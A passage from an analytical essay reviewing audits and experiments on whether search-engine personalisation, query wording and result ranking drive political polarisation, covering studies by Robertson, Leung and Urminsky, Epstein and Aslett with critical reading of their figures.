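A Republican in a Democratic city gets the more liberal results along with everyone else, so the local tilt adds to polarisation only to the extent that people live among others who agree with them. Removing the user profile would not change this tilt, because it comes from location.

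### An audit that includes DuckDuckGo

Damião and colleagues audited DuckDuckGo, Google and Yahoo in the spring of 2024, using queries about the Israel–Palestine conflict. They compared three groups of bots, adding one characteristic at a time to see its effect. The first group differed only in location, which was Israel, Saudi Arabia, Brazil or New York. The second group also had browsers set to the main local language (Hebrew, Arabic, Portuguese or English). The third group also had a browsing history from visiting 20 local news pages, which were about the conflict for some bots and about subjects such as films, health and sport for others.

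Bots with only a location or a language typed 27 queries about the conflict, such as "Gaza tunnels" and "strike Al-Ahli hospital", and 27 general ones, such as "how to tie a tie". The researchers used ChatGPT to expand ten topics suggested by HoneyComb, an organisation that investigates disinformation, into the conflict queries. Bots with a history typed only ten queries of each kind. The researchers picked the ones on which location had made the least difference, to avoid exaggerating the effect.

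Location alone made a statistically significant difference only on DuckDuckGo, for both kinds of query. On Google, the difference became significant when the browser language changed too, and on Yahoo it was never significant. The DuckDuckGo result shows that two people can type the same words about a war into a profile-free search engine and get different pages because they live in different countries. This does not break DuckDuckGo's promise, since its privacy policy allows it to use a rough location. Hannák and colleagues got identical results from DuckDuckGo across ten locations, but this may only be because those locations were all in the United States and so closer together.

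To isolate the effect of history, the researchers also ran bots with no history at the same time and compared each kind of history with none. The table gives the average D for the ten conflict queries. The last column gives the probability of gaps at least this large if history made no difference.

| Engine | Conflict-news history against none | General-news history against none | None against none | Probability if history has no effect |
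|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 0.24 | 0.22 | 0.12 | under 1% |
| DuckDuckGo | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.27 | 10% |
| Yahoo | 0.32 | 0.31 | 0.33 | 91% |

On Google, a browsing history roughly doubled the difference between two bots' results, from 0.12 to 0.24 or 0.22. Swapping the second and third links would produce the same increase of about 0.1. For general queries, the increase was about 0.05. On DuckDuckGo, the bots with a history of general news differed most from those without one, but the gap was small enough to be due to chance. Damião and colleagues write that browsing history influenced DuckDuckGo's results too, contrary to what the company claims, but their figures do not support this. DuckDuckGo's lists varied a lot between any two bots, including two with no history.

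It is also unclear from the figures why Google's results changed. Reading about the conflict and reading about sport or films changed the results by almost the same amount. If Google were tailoring results to each reader's interests, reading about the conflict should probably have changed the results for conflict queries more. Google may instead treat browsers with any cookies differently from browsers with none. The baseline is also weak, because only two bots in each location had no history.

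Damião and colleagues also conclude that engines tailored results more for conflict queries than for general ones. The averages mostly fit this, but only one of their 18 comparisons between the two kinds of query was significant after they corrected for the number of tests.

They then asked both GPT-4o and paid human raters whether the news articles in the results favoured Israel or Palestine. The slant of the articles varied by location. On Google and DuckDuckGo, pro-Palestinian articles made up a smaller share of the top three results than of the whole page, and in the human ratings this difference was largest for the bots in Israel. But the raters disagreed about the overall slant. GPT-4o rated many more articles as neutral and found more pro-Palestinian than pro-Israeli articles among the rest, while the human raters found more pro-Israeli ones. The researchers also kept human ratings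 only where at least two people agreed, which excluded the most debatable articles. The differences between locations are therefore more believable than any claim about the overall slant.

Twenty pages is much shorter than a real person's browsing history, so the effect on Google could be larger in practice. None of the four locations was in the Palestinian territories, Lebanon or Iran, because the researchers' supplier had no addresses there. The audit shows that search results vary with a person's country, but it cannot show whether they vary with a person's views, because the bots that read about the conflict read whatever local news covered it, without favouring either side.

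### How large the differences are, and whether they follow political views

User profiles change results for political queries slightly. Hannák and colleagues' volunteers saw a difference in about one link in nine across queries on all subjects, usually low on the page and often because of location. For the bots in the 2024 audit, a history changed Google's results by about as much as swapping two links near the top. Differences of this size would matter if they pushed in the same direction every day.

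Most of the evidence suggests they do not. When researchers held location constant and gave bots opposing partisan habits for more than three months, they found little difference in the slant of the bots' Google results. The main exception is Google News, which is a good reason not to dismiss the filter bubble theory for news searches. Results do reflect the politics of the places where people search.

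In the toy model of opinions, personalised ranking widened the gap between two groups only if the pages it showed them were further apart than their own views. The partisan bots in the same city got pages with almost the same slant. If real users' results are similar, removing profiles from ordinary Google searches would have almost no effect on ideological polarisation, because there is little political tailoring to remove. This is an inference from what the engines displayed, since none of the audits measured anyone's opinions.

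I am less confident about people who stay logged in to Google for years. Both of the most recent audits used bots without accounts, and a bot with a few months of history poorly represents someone with fifteen years of it. Robertson and colleagues found more personalisation among people who were logged in, and Google now uses far more account data than it did in 2017.

Each of these audits is also limited because it made everyone type the same words, while people normally choose their own queries and links. Researchers led by Robertson later compared the news that people saw in Google's results with the sites they went on to visit. They found a weak filter bubble in the results and a much stronger partisan pattern in the visits, according to Tech Policy Press' *Strong Republicans Asymmetrically Select Into Echo Chambers When Searching Google, Researchers Conclude*.

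## Is it the ranking or the searcher that narrows what people see?

People on the left and right can reach different pages even without user profiles, because they may type different search terms and then click different links. The search terms are the harder problem for a search engine that doesn't profile users, since it has to respond to whatever words it gets.

### What Google showed and what people opened

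Robertson, Green and colleagues (2022), in *Engagement Outweighs Exposure to Partisan and Unreliable News within Google Search*, compared what Google shows people with what they choose. *Nature* published a version of the study in 2023. Around the American elections of 2018 and 2020, volunteers answered a survey about their politics and installed a browser extension that saved the first page of results from each of their Google searches. The published version covers 102,114 of these pages from 275 people in 2018 and 226,035 from 418 people in 2020, according to Stening (2023), in *New research pushes back against charge that Google search engine creates partisan 'filter bubble'*. The other figures here come from the 2022 preprint, whose samples differed slightly.

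The researchers scored each news site from −1, if only registered Democrats shared it on Twitter, to +1, if only registered Republicans did. To score a results page, they averaged the scores of the top site, the top two, the top three and so on, then averaged those averages, so high-ranked sites counted for more. A page with sites at +0.6, 0 and −0.3, in that order, scores 0.33, although its plain average is 0.10.

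They then calculated separate averages for the news sites that Google showed each person, the sites the person opened within a minute of seeing the results, and all the news sites the person visited by any route. The table gives the gap between the average strong Republican and the average strong Democrat.

| News sites | Gap in 2018 | Gap in 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Shown in Google results | 0.062 | 0.037 |
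| Opened from Google results | 0.106 | 0.096 |
| Visited by any route | 0.206 | 0.134 |

On this scale, the *Washington Post* and the *New York Times* are 0.026 apart, and Fox News and Breitbart are 0.134 apart. In 2020, the news Google showed strong partisans differed by little more than those two newspapers do, while the news they read across the whole web differed by as much as Fox News does from Breitbart. Even the largest gap in the table covers only a tenth of the scale. News also made up only 7% of the average participant's web visits in 2018 and 3% in 2020.

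Selective exposure is the habit of choosing political information that agrees with one's existing beliefs. It differs from biased assimilation, which concerns how people judge a page they are reading. Selective exposure would produce widening gaps like those in the table. Robertson and colleagues also found that people rarely visited unreliable news sites, and that about 12% of participants accounted for 90% of those visits. According to the researchers' account in Tech Policy Press, search contributed little to these visits compared with going straight to a favourite site or following links from elsewhere.

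Selective clicking can keep readers polarised even when everyone sees the same ranking. In the toy model, the gap stayed at 0.80 when readers of a shared list gave the other side's pages a third of the weight they gave their own side's. Sending three-quarters of their clicks to their own side would have the same effect, and a larger share would widen the gap. The Twitter scores cannot show whether real readers are past that threshold, because they describe who shares a site, not how extreme its pages are.

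### How much the click data can prove

Robertson and colleagues concluded that users' own choices, more than Google's ranking, drive contact with partisan news. Their extension recorded real results pages, which reflected the user's profile, location and query, so the exposure gap of 0.037 to 0.062 already includes any effect of the profile. Unless another influence was offsetting it, that effect was no larger than the gap, which limits how much removing the profile could have changed what people saw. In 2018 the researchers also asked participants to stay logged in to Google, so this evidence covers people with established accounts, whom the bot audits could not cover.

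Unlike the group's earlier audit, which used private windows, the study had no unpersonalised page to compare with each real one, so it cannot show what these people would have seen without a profile. The researchers instead adjusted statistically for what people had searched for. In 2020, strong Republicans saw slightly more right-leaning news than independents did, but the difference was no longer significant after this adjustment. Robertson and colleagues take this as a sign that queries, rather than personalisation, explain the small gap in exposure.

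The study's control for search queries has a weakness. The researchers summarised each person's queries over the whole study as nine numbers, based on which words tend to occur together. But someone's searches over several weeks are also much of what Google would use to build a user profile. If searches for hunting gear led Google to rank conservative sites higher for that person, the analysis would attribute the effect to the queries. It therefore cannot separate the effect of how people word political questions from the effect of Google responding to their search history.

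The clicks are easier to interpret. Even after accounting for queries, strong Republicans opened more right-leaning sites than independents did, by 0.09 in 2018 and 0.06 in 2020, while strong Democrats did not differ significantly from independents. Clicks also partly reflect the ranking, since people tend to open results near the top.

As in the Google News audit, the scores apply to whole sites, so the study would miss differences between articles from the same outlet. The participants were volunteers who let researchers log their browsing, and the 2018 survey deliberately recruited extra partisans, so 36% of its participants were strong Democrats and 27% strong Republicans. The extension worked only on desktop computers and ignored private windows, so it may have missed political searches by people who worry about filter bubbles.

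David Lazer, one of the researchers, told Stening that Google could plausibly favour news sites people already visit, but "they don't." Matter and Hodler did find a boost for sites their bots had visited, but both findings can be true if the boost is too weak to change the political slant of a results page.

### How beliefs get into the query

Between the November 2020 presidential election and Joe Biden's inauguration, people in more Republican states were more likely to search for "Trump won" or "Trump win" than for the same phrases about Biden, with a correlation of 0.53 with the Republican share of the vote. *The narrow search effect and how broadening search promotes belief updating* (Leung and Urminsky, 2025) opens with this example of the narrow search effect, in which people word queries to fit what they already believe and the results then maintain those beliefs.

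Confirmation bias may lead people to ask questions that invite the answer they expect, or to dismiss unwelcome answers when they see them. Broader results can help people who ask leading questions, but can do little for those who reject results they disagree with, as the model of biased assimilation predicts. Leung and Urminsky ran 21 studies with 9,906 participants, mostly to test the role of people's questions.

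In one study, 768 people rated their beliefs on six topics and then wrote the query they would type into Google to learn more. A research assistant unaware of the hypothesis rated the direction of each query. Depending on the topic, between 9% and 34% of the queries were slanted, and they tended to lean towards the writer's existing belief. The correlations were weak, at 0.13 to 0.24, so beliefs accounted for roughly 2% to 6% of the variation in wording. The link was stronger (0.34) when 713 other people chose a food or drink whose health effects they were unsure about. Only 8% of them said they had worded the query to confirm what they thought, so most of this narrowing seems to be unintentional.

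The next studies tested whether the wording of a search changes beliefs. Leung and Urminsky randomly assigned 1,658 people to one of two opposing queries, such as "nuclear energy is good" and "nuclear energy is bad", so the two groups should have started with similar views on average. The participants ran the search on Google and then rated their beliefs. The last column of the table gives Cohen's d, the difference between the groups' averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

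| Topic | Queries that leaned one way | Correlation between belief and wording | Effect of opposing queries on beliefs (d) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economic impact of coronavirus | 34% | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| Health effects of caffeine | 25% | 0.13 | 1.08 |
| Nuclear energy | 17% | 0.19 | 1.39 |
| Future gas prices | 16% | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| Bitcoin | 13% | 0.21 | 0.69 |
| Future crime rates | 9% | 0.13 | 0.29 |

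A d of 1.39 means that, after searching, the average person who searched for "nuclear energy is good" viewed nuclear energy more favourably than about nine in ten of those who searched for the opposite. For crime rates, the figure is about six in ten. These are large effects for one search. In a follow-up test, people who were assigned different queries but saw identical results ended with the same beliefs, so the queries were not responsible.

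However, the experiment gave everybody a slanted query, while most people in the earlier study wrote a neutral one, as the other two columns show. The column of effects shows how far opposing queries can push people apart. Crime, the topic closest to party politics, had the fewest leaning queries and the smallest effect.

Another version let 674 people choose the food or drink. An experimental search engine then secretly showed them Google's results for either its health benefits or its health risks. The two groups' average beliefs differed by 0.68 points on a seven-point scale. The paper reports an effect size of 1.97, but its test statistic implies about 0.35, which fits the other results much better.

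Query wording also matters with chatbots. In a study of 774 people, participants read an answer from ChatGPT (GPT-3.5) to one of two opposing queries. The answers acknowledged the other side, but beliefs still moved in the direction of the query, with an effect size (d) of about 0.5 for gas prices, crime and nuclear energy. Wording also affected what people did. Among 346 students in the Netherlands, 52% of those who searched for caffeine's benefits chose a caffeinated energy drink to take home, compared with 36% of those who searched for its risks.

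### What this means for an engine without profiles

In the toy ranking formula, the query is part of the base score, so setting λ to zero does not change its influence. If one person asks DuckDuckGo about the dangers of nuclear power and another asks about its advantages, they should get different pages. An engine that keeps no records of its users can still get a hint of their beliefs from each search. The last row of the toy model's table covers this case, and the gap still grew.

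One of Leung and Urminsky's studies comes close to measuring how much a shared query would help. They asked 751 people for their views on caffeine and health, had them search, and asked again. Half used their own queries and half had to type "caffeine health benefits and risks". People who started one point apart on the seven-point scale ended 0.64 points apart on average if they used their own queries, and 0.55 points apart if they used the shared one.

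The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.029) but small. Noise in the ratings makes any starting gap appear to shrink, so only the comparison between the two conditions is informative. The slant of people's own queries explained about 0.045 of the 0.64, or 7%. Most of the disagreement about caffeine remained after a search in which everybody typed the same thing. This finding concerns factual polarisation on a subject few people feel strongly about, but it still suggests that showing everyone the same results closes only part of a gap.

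### Whether people word political questions differently

The clearest political evidence concerns abortion. *Algorithmic Amplification of biases on Google Search* reports on a June 2022 survey of 227 people, nearly all of them students aged 18 to 20 at one American university. Participants imagined seeing social media posts, such as one about a doctor who lost their licence for performing an abortion, and wrote a search query to find out more. The pro-life and pro-choice groups wrote queries that meant much the same but used different words. The two groups' search results differed from each other by at least 16% more than those of randomly formed groups did. There was no such difference for queries about whether to wash a chicken before cooking it.

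The researchers then ran the same queries on blank profiles with no search history. The two sides still got different results because their attitudes affected how they worded their queries. But the link between people's attitudes and the partisan lean of their sources weakened, and pro-life participants no longer tended to get less credible sources on a question about a false claim. The published version, *Searching for Affirmation* (2025), describes the effect of wording as consistent but smaller without personalisation.

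The user profile seems to have strengthened the tilt, which is some evidence against the idea that only the searcher matters. It isn't conclusive, because moving the searches from participants' own computers to a laboratory also removed differences in location and timing.

The same paper suggests how a shared ranking could sort people by politics. If pro-life users tend to choose the same words and click on the same links, an engine that learns from clicks will associate those words with those links. The next person who uses that vocabulary then gets pages that like-minded people chose earlier. The engine can do this with pooled clicks, without profiling any individual. The researchers were speculating and did not observe Google doing this.

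*It matters how you google it?* (2024) compared the effects of query wording and search history by sending automated searches to Google that varied both. It used queries about immigration and climate change that earlier research had linked to people's politics. Different wording led to substantially different sources, but different search histories did not. A search engine that does not profile users would have ignored the search history but still responded to the wording.

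It is less clear how often ordinary voters choose such different words. *Searching differently?* (2024), a survey of 1,994 people in the Netherlands, found that the wording of queries was related to political position, but in different ways for immigration and for climate change. *Google, how should I vote?* (Vziatysheva, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2026) surveyed a representative sample of Swiss citizens before votes on retirement policy in 2024 and found no direct evidence of selective exposure in their queries. Perhaps pensions have fewer partisan catchphrases than abortion. *How affect shapes online information seeking about political actors* (Puschmann, Rauxloh and colleagues, 2025) combined browsing records and survey answers from 1,863 Germans and found that both sympathy and antipathy played a part in searches for politicians. Someone who searches for an opponent's name may be curious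 or hostile, so a count of names would be a poor guide to which side they are reading.

Search engines also differ in how much a query's slant affects their results. *Search engines in polarized media environment* (2025) examined Google and Bing before the 2024 American election. On Bing, Republican-leaning queries reduced the odds that a source would be left-leaning by 12% compared with neutral queries, but Google showed no such effect. The audit did not cover DuckDuckGo, which might show the same effect as Bing because it takes most of its links from there. *Social and Political Framing in Search Engine Results* (2025) examined news results from Google, Bing and DuckDuckGo, and found that ideologically worded queries made the results more slanted.

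Rönnback, Emmery and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Search Engines in the Amplification and Suppression of LGBTIQ+ Polarization*, found a larger contrast. They sent neutral queries such as "gay rights" and hostile ones such as "gay agenda" to four engines in Britain, France and Germany, using browsers without accounts or cookies. Switching from neutral to hostile wording raised the share of results from sites with a record of disinformation from 3% to 9% on Mojeek, which does not profile users, and from 0.1% to 1.4% on Google. Local specialists helped to write the queries, so the study does not show how often real people type them. But someone who already searches in hostile terms and moves from Google to Mojeek to avoid a filter bubble could get results that follow their wording more closely than before.

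### Broadening the results instead of removing the profile

If narrow queries are part of the problem, the simplest remedy would be to search again. Leung and Urminsky tested this with 130 people, half of whom ran a second search on caffeine. Their final beliefs matched their original ones at least as closely as those of people who searched once (a correlation of 0.73 against 0.58). There was no sign of a benefit, though the sample was too small to rule out a modest one. Asking people beforehand to imagine how the opposite query might have changed their beliefs worked better. Among 431 people, this roughly halved the gap in beliefs between those who searched for caffeine's benefits and those who searched for its risks, from 1.67 points to 0.87.

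Leung and Urminsky then varied the results instead of the searchers. Participants wrote their own queries for an experimental search engine or chatbot, which gave either the usual answer or a broader one without telling them. In one version, the engine alternated Google's results for the participant's query with results for "caffeine health risks and benefits". In the chatbot version, hidden instructions asked ChatGPT for either the most relevant and accurate answer or a balanced one that covered several perspectives, both limited to about 250 words. The table gives average beliefs afterwards on a seven-point scale, where higher numbers are more positive.

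| Topic and tool | People | Usual answer | Broadened answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Age and thinking ability, search engine | 770 | 3.28 | 3.88 |
| Caffeine, search engine | 193 | 4.22 | 4.72 |
| Age and mental ability, chatbot | 793 | 3.40 | 3.98 |

Each shift was statistically significant. A fourth experiment, with 333 people, on caffeine, also found that beliefs moved toward whichever results the engine displayed. Participants did not rate the broadened answers as detectably less useful or relevant in any of the four experiments. The two largest, with nearly 800 people each, would probably have detected a drop of about a fifth of a standard deviation, so any loss was small. But participants gave these ratings after a single search in an experiment, so the ratings may not predict which engine people would choose for everyday use.

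These results are weaker evidence about polarisation than they seem. If two camps stand at 3 and 5 and broadened results move everyone up by 0.6, the average rises by as much as it did in the first row of the table, but the camps are still two points apart. To show that a gap has closed, researchers need each person's belief before and after the search, as in the study of the shared caffeine query. In the broadening experiments, researchers asked about beliefs only after the search, and nobody checked days later whether the new beliefs had lasted.

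The topics were also mild. Leung and Urminsky chose the question about ageing because critics of President Biden were making an issue of his age, but they left out his name to avoid partisan reactions. They acknowledge that the benefits of broadening may be more limited on politically polarised topics. Broadening works only if people's beliefs are flexible enough to respond to new information, and this is least likely among strong partisans, the group of most concern in polarisation research.

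Broadening can also do harm when a question has a settled answer. The paper's example is where Barack Obama was born. Mixing in other perspectives would dilute the falsehood for people who searched for it, but introduce it to people who had not. For a question such as the opening hours of the Eiffel Tower, broader results would only make the answer harder to find. An engine would need to recognise which kind of question it had received and write a balanced version of any query, which the researchers did by hand for a few topics. When Leung and Urminsky tried Microsoft's AI-assisted Bing, it did some of this automatically, turning "nuclear energy is good" into "nuclear energy pros and cons". But it did so inconsistently, and opposing queries about caffeine still led people to different beliefs.

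In a small survey of 101 people, 84% said they would be interested in a "Search Broadly" button, so there may be some demand for such a feature. But people can say they are interested and then not use the button, in which case it wouldn't help them. Hardly anybody in the experiments thought their own query was biased, so many of the people who would benefit might not see a reason to use it.

The political test closest to real use is an older study, *Promoting Civil Discourse Through Search Engine Diversity*, by Yom-Tov, Dumais and Guo. They analysed data from a popular search engine and confirmed that people preferred news that agreed with them. Readers were more willing to open an article from the other side if its vocabulary resembled that of their own side, so they chose opposing articles on that basis and showed them to real searchers. Opposing pages whose language was closer than average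 to the reader's own got 38% more clicks than the rest. People who saw the more varied results went on to read more varied news and became more interested in news overall. The study measured reading rather than opinions, so its results concern selective exposure and are not direct evidence about ideological or affective polarisation.

Their method requires knowing how a reader's own side writes, and therefore which side the reader is on. This is personalisation, used to widen what someone sees. A profile-free search engine could not offer it without giving up its main promise, but it could adopt Leung and Urminsky's kind of broadening, which needs only the query.

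## How far can the order of results change opinions?

A search engine that shows everyone the same results for the same query still has to put one page first, and that choice can affect what people believe. Non-personalised ranking doesn't remove this influence, so it matters how strong the influence is.

### Why people follow the order

Most searchers never get far down the list. In a 2015 paper in *PNAS*, the psychologist Robert Epstein and Ronald Robertson, who later led the audits of real Google users, cite an analysis of about 300 million clicks. The first result drew 32.5% of them, the second drew 17.6%, and everything beyond the first page drew 8.5%. The paper, which Epstein (2023) reprinted in testimony to the US Senate, also cites eye-tracking studies in which people focused on the top results even when more relevant ones were lower down.

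Epstein and Li (2024), in *Can biased search results change people's opinions about anything at all?*, trace people's trust in high-ranked results to routine searches. They put the share of searches for simple facts at about 86%, and the answer to these is nearly always at the top. People learn that higher results are better, then apply that lesson to questions such as "is fracking safe?", where the top page may present only one side of an argument.

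The top results don't always deserve this trust. In *The Impact of Web Search Result Quality on Decision-Making*, Merker, Merker and Bondarenko had ten assessors rate Google's first four results for 30 questions that compare two options. The quality of these pages did not correlate with their position. The assessors saw only the first four results, so pages much lower down may still be worse.

### An election on a mock search engine

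Epstein and Robertson tested whether the order of search results alone could change votes. They built a mock search engine containing 30 real web pages about the 2010 Australian election, in which Julia Gillard faced Tony Abbott. They chose this election because Americans were unlikely to have a view on it. Participants read short biographies of the candidates, rated them and said whom they would vote for. They then searched for up to 15 minutes and answered the same questions again.

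All participants could open the same 30 pages. Independent raters had scored how strongly each page favoured Gillard or Abbott, and the researchers used the scores to make three rankings. One ran from the most pro-Gillard page to the most pro-Abbott, another ran the opposite way, and a third favoured neither candidate. Epstein and Robertson call the resulting change in opinion the search engine manipulation effect.

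After three laboratory experiments with 102 people each, the researchers ran a larger one online with 2,100 Americans. They disguised the slant by swapping the third result with the 28th, so that the first page contained one result for the other side. Only 8.6% of the people who saw a slanted ranking showed signs of having noticed, and these people shifted towards the favoured side at least as much as the rest.

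| Ranking (700 people each) | Gillard votes before | Gillard votes after | Abbott votes before | Abbott votes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favoured Gillard | 317 | 489 | 383 | 211 |
| Favoured Abbott | 316 | 228 | 384 | 472 |
| Favoured neither | 333 | 377 | 367 | 323 |

### What a shift of 37% means

Epstein and Robertson summarise such results with a measure that they call vote manipulation power, or VMP. Let x be the number of people in the two slanted groups who chose the favoured candidate before searching, and x′ the number who chose that candidate afterwards:

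VMP = (x′ − x) / x

Here x is 317 + 384 = 701 and x′ is 489 + 472 = 961. The VMP is therefore 260/701, or 37.1%.

The favoured candidates gained 260 votes among 1,400 people, a net change of about 19 in every 100, so the VMP of 37% is not the share of people who changed their minds. The VMP is twice as large because it divides the gain by the number of people who already supported the favoured candidate, only about half of the total. Katharina Zweig, in *Watching the watchers*, objects that the measure adds together the effects of two opposite manipulations, although a real manipulator would attempt only one. She is right that the original paper wrongly describes the VMP as the proportion of undecided voters whom rankings can sway.

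For polarisation, though, the VMP is useful because, with two candidates and two randomly chosen groups, it is always close to the gap between the groups after searching. Before searching, about 45% of each slanted group favoured Gillard. After an average of five minutes with opposite rankings, 70% of one group and 33% of the other did, a gap of 37 points. This is the best evidence for the third link in Pariser's argument, that the order of pages can change what people think.

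The VMP can also stand for a winning margin. *The Video Manipulation Effect (VME)*, a later paper from Epstein's group about the order of YouTube videos, explains that if a group starts evenly split, its VMP equals the margin afterwards. Epstein and Robertson use this to estimate the largest margin that a slanted engine could overturn:

W = i × u × VMP

Here i is the share of voters with internet access and u is the share of those voters who are undecided. If 80% of voters are online, 10% of those are undecided and the VMP is 25%, W is 2%. Only one voter in a hundred has to change sides to produce a two-point margin.

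### Warnings and alternating results

Epstein, Robertson and colleagues (2017), in *Suppressing the Search Engine Manipulation Effect (SEME)*, repeated the experiment with 3,600 people, most of them American, using the 2015 British election between David Cameron and Ed Miliband. Without a warning, the VMP was 39.0%. A banner naming the candidate the ranking favoured cut it to 22.1%. When the engine also marked which candidate each result favoured, people clicked further down the list and the VMP fell to 13.8%.

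Only a ranking that alternated between the two candidates prevented the effect. An engine could follow such an equal-time rule without knowing anything about the searcher, but it would have to judge which side every page was on. The researchers needed four human raters to do that for one pair of politicians. Epstein and Li concede that equal time would make most search results worthless, because people use a search engine to have pages sorted from best to worst, but they suggest a possible exception for political candidates.

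Alternating results also does not change how persuasive the pages are. In the Australian experiment, Gillard gained 44 votes among people whose ranking favoured neither candidate. Zweig takes this as a hint that the material made her look like the better candidate.

### Would the effect be as large in real life?

The 37% comes from people who knew almost nothing about the candidates. The table orders the experiments by how familiar participants said they were with the candidates or arguments, on a scale from 1 to 10. All the experiments measure the shift in the same way.

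| Subject | Average familiarity | Shift (VMP) |
|---|---|---|
| Australian election, three laboratory runs | 1.4 | 48%, 63%, 37% |
| Australian election, online | 1.9 | 37% |
| Whether AI is useful or dangerous | 3.1 | 25% |
| Whether fracking is helpful or dangerous | 3.6 and 4.2 | 31% |
| British election | 5.2 and 2.8 | 39% |
| Whether people are born gay or choose to be | 7.3 | 18% |
| Indian election of 2014 | 7.7 to 8.5 | 11% |
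| Trump against Clinton, 2016, first search | 8.1 and 8.0 | 14% |

Where familiarity was above 7, the shift was between 11% and 18%, roughly a third of the shift for unfamiliar candidates. The Indian experiment is the most realistic, because Epstein and Robertson ran it during the campaign with 2,150 people who had not yet voted. The favoured candidates gained 77 votes, which Zweig translates into 2% to 4% of each group and still considers important in a close election.

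A change in opinion after a single session is also weak evidence of a lasting one. Epstein and Robertson acknowledge that the effect may be transient, but argue that a real engine could show people slanted results hundreds of times. Epstein, Newland and Tang (2025), in *The “multiple exposure effect” (MEE)*, tested repetition with undecided American voters in May 2016. The VMP rose from 14.3% after one search to 20.2% after two and 22.6% after three, so the extra gain shrank with each search. Only 176 people saw slanted results three times, so the gain was about a dozen votes after the first search and about seven more by the third. Nobody asked the participants weeks later how they would vote, so the study supports the claim that repetition increases the effect but doesn't show whether the effect lasts.

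Real voters also hear from the other side. Epstein and Robertson reply that one company dominates search in most countries, so a candidate whom it ranks low cannot buy a rival ranking. But the candidate can still appear on television, and voters still talk to friends. Economists estimated that the arrival of Fox News shifted between 0.4% and 0.7% of votes towards conservatives in 2000, which Epstein and Robertson call small compared with the effect they found. But if the VMP in the formula above is 10.6%, as in India, instead of 25%, a slanted engine would change the votes of about 0.4% of the electorate, which is similar to the effect of Fox News.

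In *The Multiple Platforms Effect (MPE)* (2025), Epstein, Newland and Peeler showed undecided voters content with similar slants on imitations of Google, Alexa and X, one after another. Votes for the favoured candidate rose by 42.4% after the first platform, 56.5% after the second and 66.7% after the third. Because the objection concerns competing sources, a second platform with the opposite slant would have been a better test of what happens in a contested campaign.

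The rankings were also far more lopsided than any the audits have found. On a scale from −5 to +5, the two slanted British lists scored −2.86 and +2.83, which is 57% of the scale apart. In the study of real Google users around the 2018 election, the news shown to strong Democrats and strong Republicans differed by about 3% of that study's scale. If the effect shrank in proportion, a 39-point gap between the experiment's two groups would become about 2 points. This is a rough estimate, because one scale applies to pages and the other to whole sites, and nobody has shown that the effect is proportional.

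Epstein and Li reply that search results can be slanted without anyone manipulating them, since any ranking of pages on an open question will put one view first. That is true, but the slant may still be small. They also cite 15 works as full or partial replications, about half of them by other teams. One of the 15 is about how click requirements affect people's willingness to disclose personal information, so the list overstates how often others have reproduced the result.

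These doubts matter most when Epstein extends his claims from the laboratory to actual votes. According to the Los Angeles Times' *This psychologist claims Google search results unfairly steer voters to the left* (2019), he tracked 47,300 searches by dozens of undecided voters in three Californian congressional districts. Because mainstream outlets such as the *New York Times* dominated Google's results, he projected that Google's choice of sources had persuaded 35,455 undecided voters to vote for a Democrat. Nobody observed those voters changing their minds, so the number depends on a model of how people respond to slanted results, and on treating a page full of mainstream news as slanted.

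### What targeting would add

Epstein and Robertson say in their summary that slanted rankings can shift undecided voters by 20% or more. Zweig traces the 20% to the Indian experiment, where the measured figure was 10.6%. Epstein and Robertson raised it to 19.8% by leaving out 56 people who supported the favoured candidate before searching but not afterwards. They reasoned that a company that customises rankings would not show slanted results to people who would react against them.

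Leaving those 56 people out raises the net gain from 77 votes to 133. This is an upper limit on what this kind of targeting could add, because a company could not know in advance whom to leave out, and some of the 56 may have changed their minds for unrelated reasons. Non-personalised ranking would prevent a manipulator from gaining the extra 56 votes, but not the first 77.

The paper also reports much larger shifts in particular groups, up to 80% among moderate Republicans in the American experiment. Zweig warns that anyone who tests enough subgroups will find a dramatic shift by chance. If some groups really are that susceptible, a user profile would help a manipulator find them.

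Personal data could also make the same slant more persuasive. Epstein and Li write that showing people content from sources they trust can "dramatically increase" the effect of slanted results, which they call the digital personalisation effect. A 2025 paper in *Computers in Human Behavior*, listed in the *internet studies* publications of Epstein's institute, AIBRT, sets out to quantify it. If the effect is real, profiles could matter even where left and right see equally slanted pages, because each side would get the message from an outlet it already trusts. The experiments come from one group, which uses imitation platforms, and they concern how far a message persuades people, not whether two camps move apart.

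### When searching raises belief in false news

Rankings can mislead in ways other than slant. Schools and fact-checking groups often advise people to search online when a story looks doubtful. Aslett, Sanderson and colleagues tested this advice in five experiments with Americans, reported in *Online searches to evaluate misinformation can increase its perceived veracity* (*Nature*, 2023). They picked popular new articles from mainstream and low-quality sites, and six professional fact-checkers judged which were true and which were false or misleading. Participants rated the articles with or without encouragement to search.

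| Experiment | Change in share rating false articles true | Change in share rating true articles true |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Separate groups, new articles | +5.7 points | +7.2 points |
| 2. Same people before and after searching | +7.1 points | +2.1 points (not significant) |
| 3. The same articles, three to six months later | +6.6 points | +4.7 points |
| 4. Articles about COVID-19 | +6.7 points | +3.0 points (not significant) |
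| 5. Separate groups, Google results recorded | +10.7 points | +15.0 points |

Searching made people more likely to believe the articles they were checking. In the second experiment, 17.6% of those who had correctly called a false article false changed their answer to true after searching. Only 5.8% of those who had wrongly called a false article true changed their answer to false.

The fifth experiment suggests part of the reason. A browser extension recorded the first ten Google results that people saw. Searching raised belief in false articles among people for whom at least a tenth of the links came from unreliable news sites, but made no difference among those who saw only very reliable sites. Aslett and colleagues point out that this comparison cannot prove that the quality of the results caused the difference, because people were not randomly assigned to good or bad results. People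 who search less skilfully may also be more likely to believe false articles.

Low-quality results often come from "data voids", subjects that few reliable pages cover. Publishers of false stories use distinctive phrases and copy each other, so searching for one of those phrases brings up pages that seem to confirm the story. One article claimed that the United States faced an "engineered famine". None of the queries that used "famine" without "engineered" returned an unreliable source, but 63% of those that included "engineered" did. When people pasted in the headline or address of a false article, 77% of searches returned at least one unreliable site, compared with 21% of other searches. People with weaker digital skills were more likely to do this. Agreeing with the article's politics had a smaller and statistically uncertain link with seeing unreliable results.

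Searching can also lower people's trust in misleading content. *COVID-19 misinformation on YouTube* reports an experiment in which 104 people watched misleading videos and then searched the internet. Their average credibility rating for the videos fell from 2.2 to 1.9. They already found the videos fairly unconvincing before searching, which may have led them to look for rebuttals. In a second part of their study, Merker and colleagues showed 442 German students Google's top four results for everyday choices, and 38% of the responses changed. However, the study had no group that decided twice without seeing results. Higher-quality pages were more likely to influence the decision.

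### What reaches everyone when the ranking is the same

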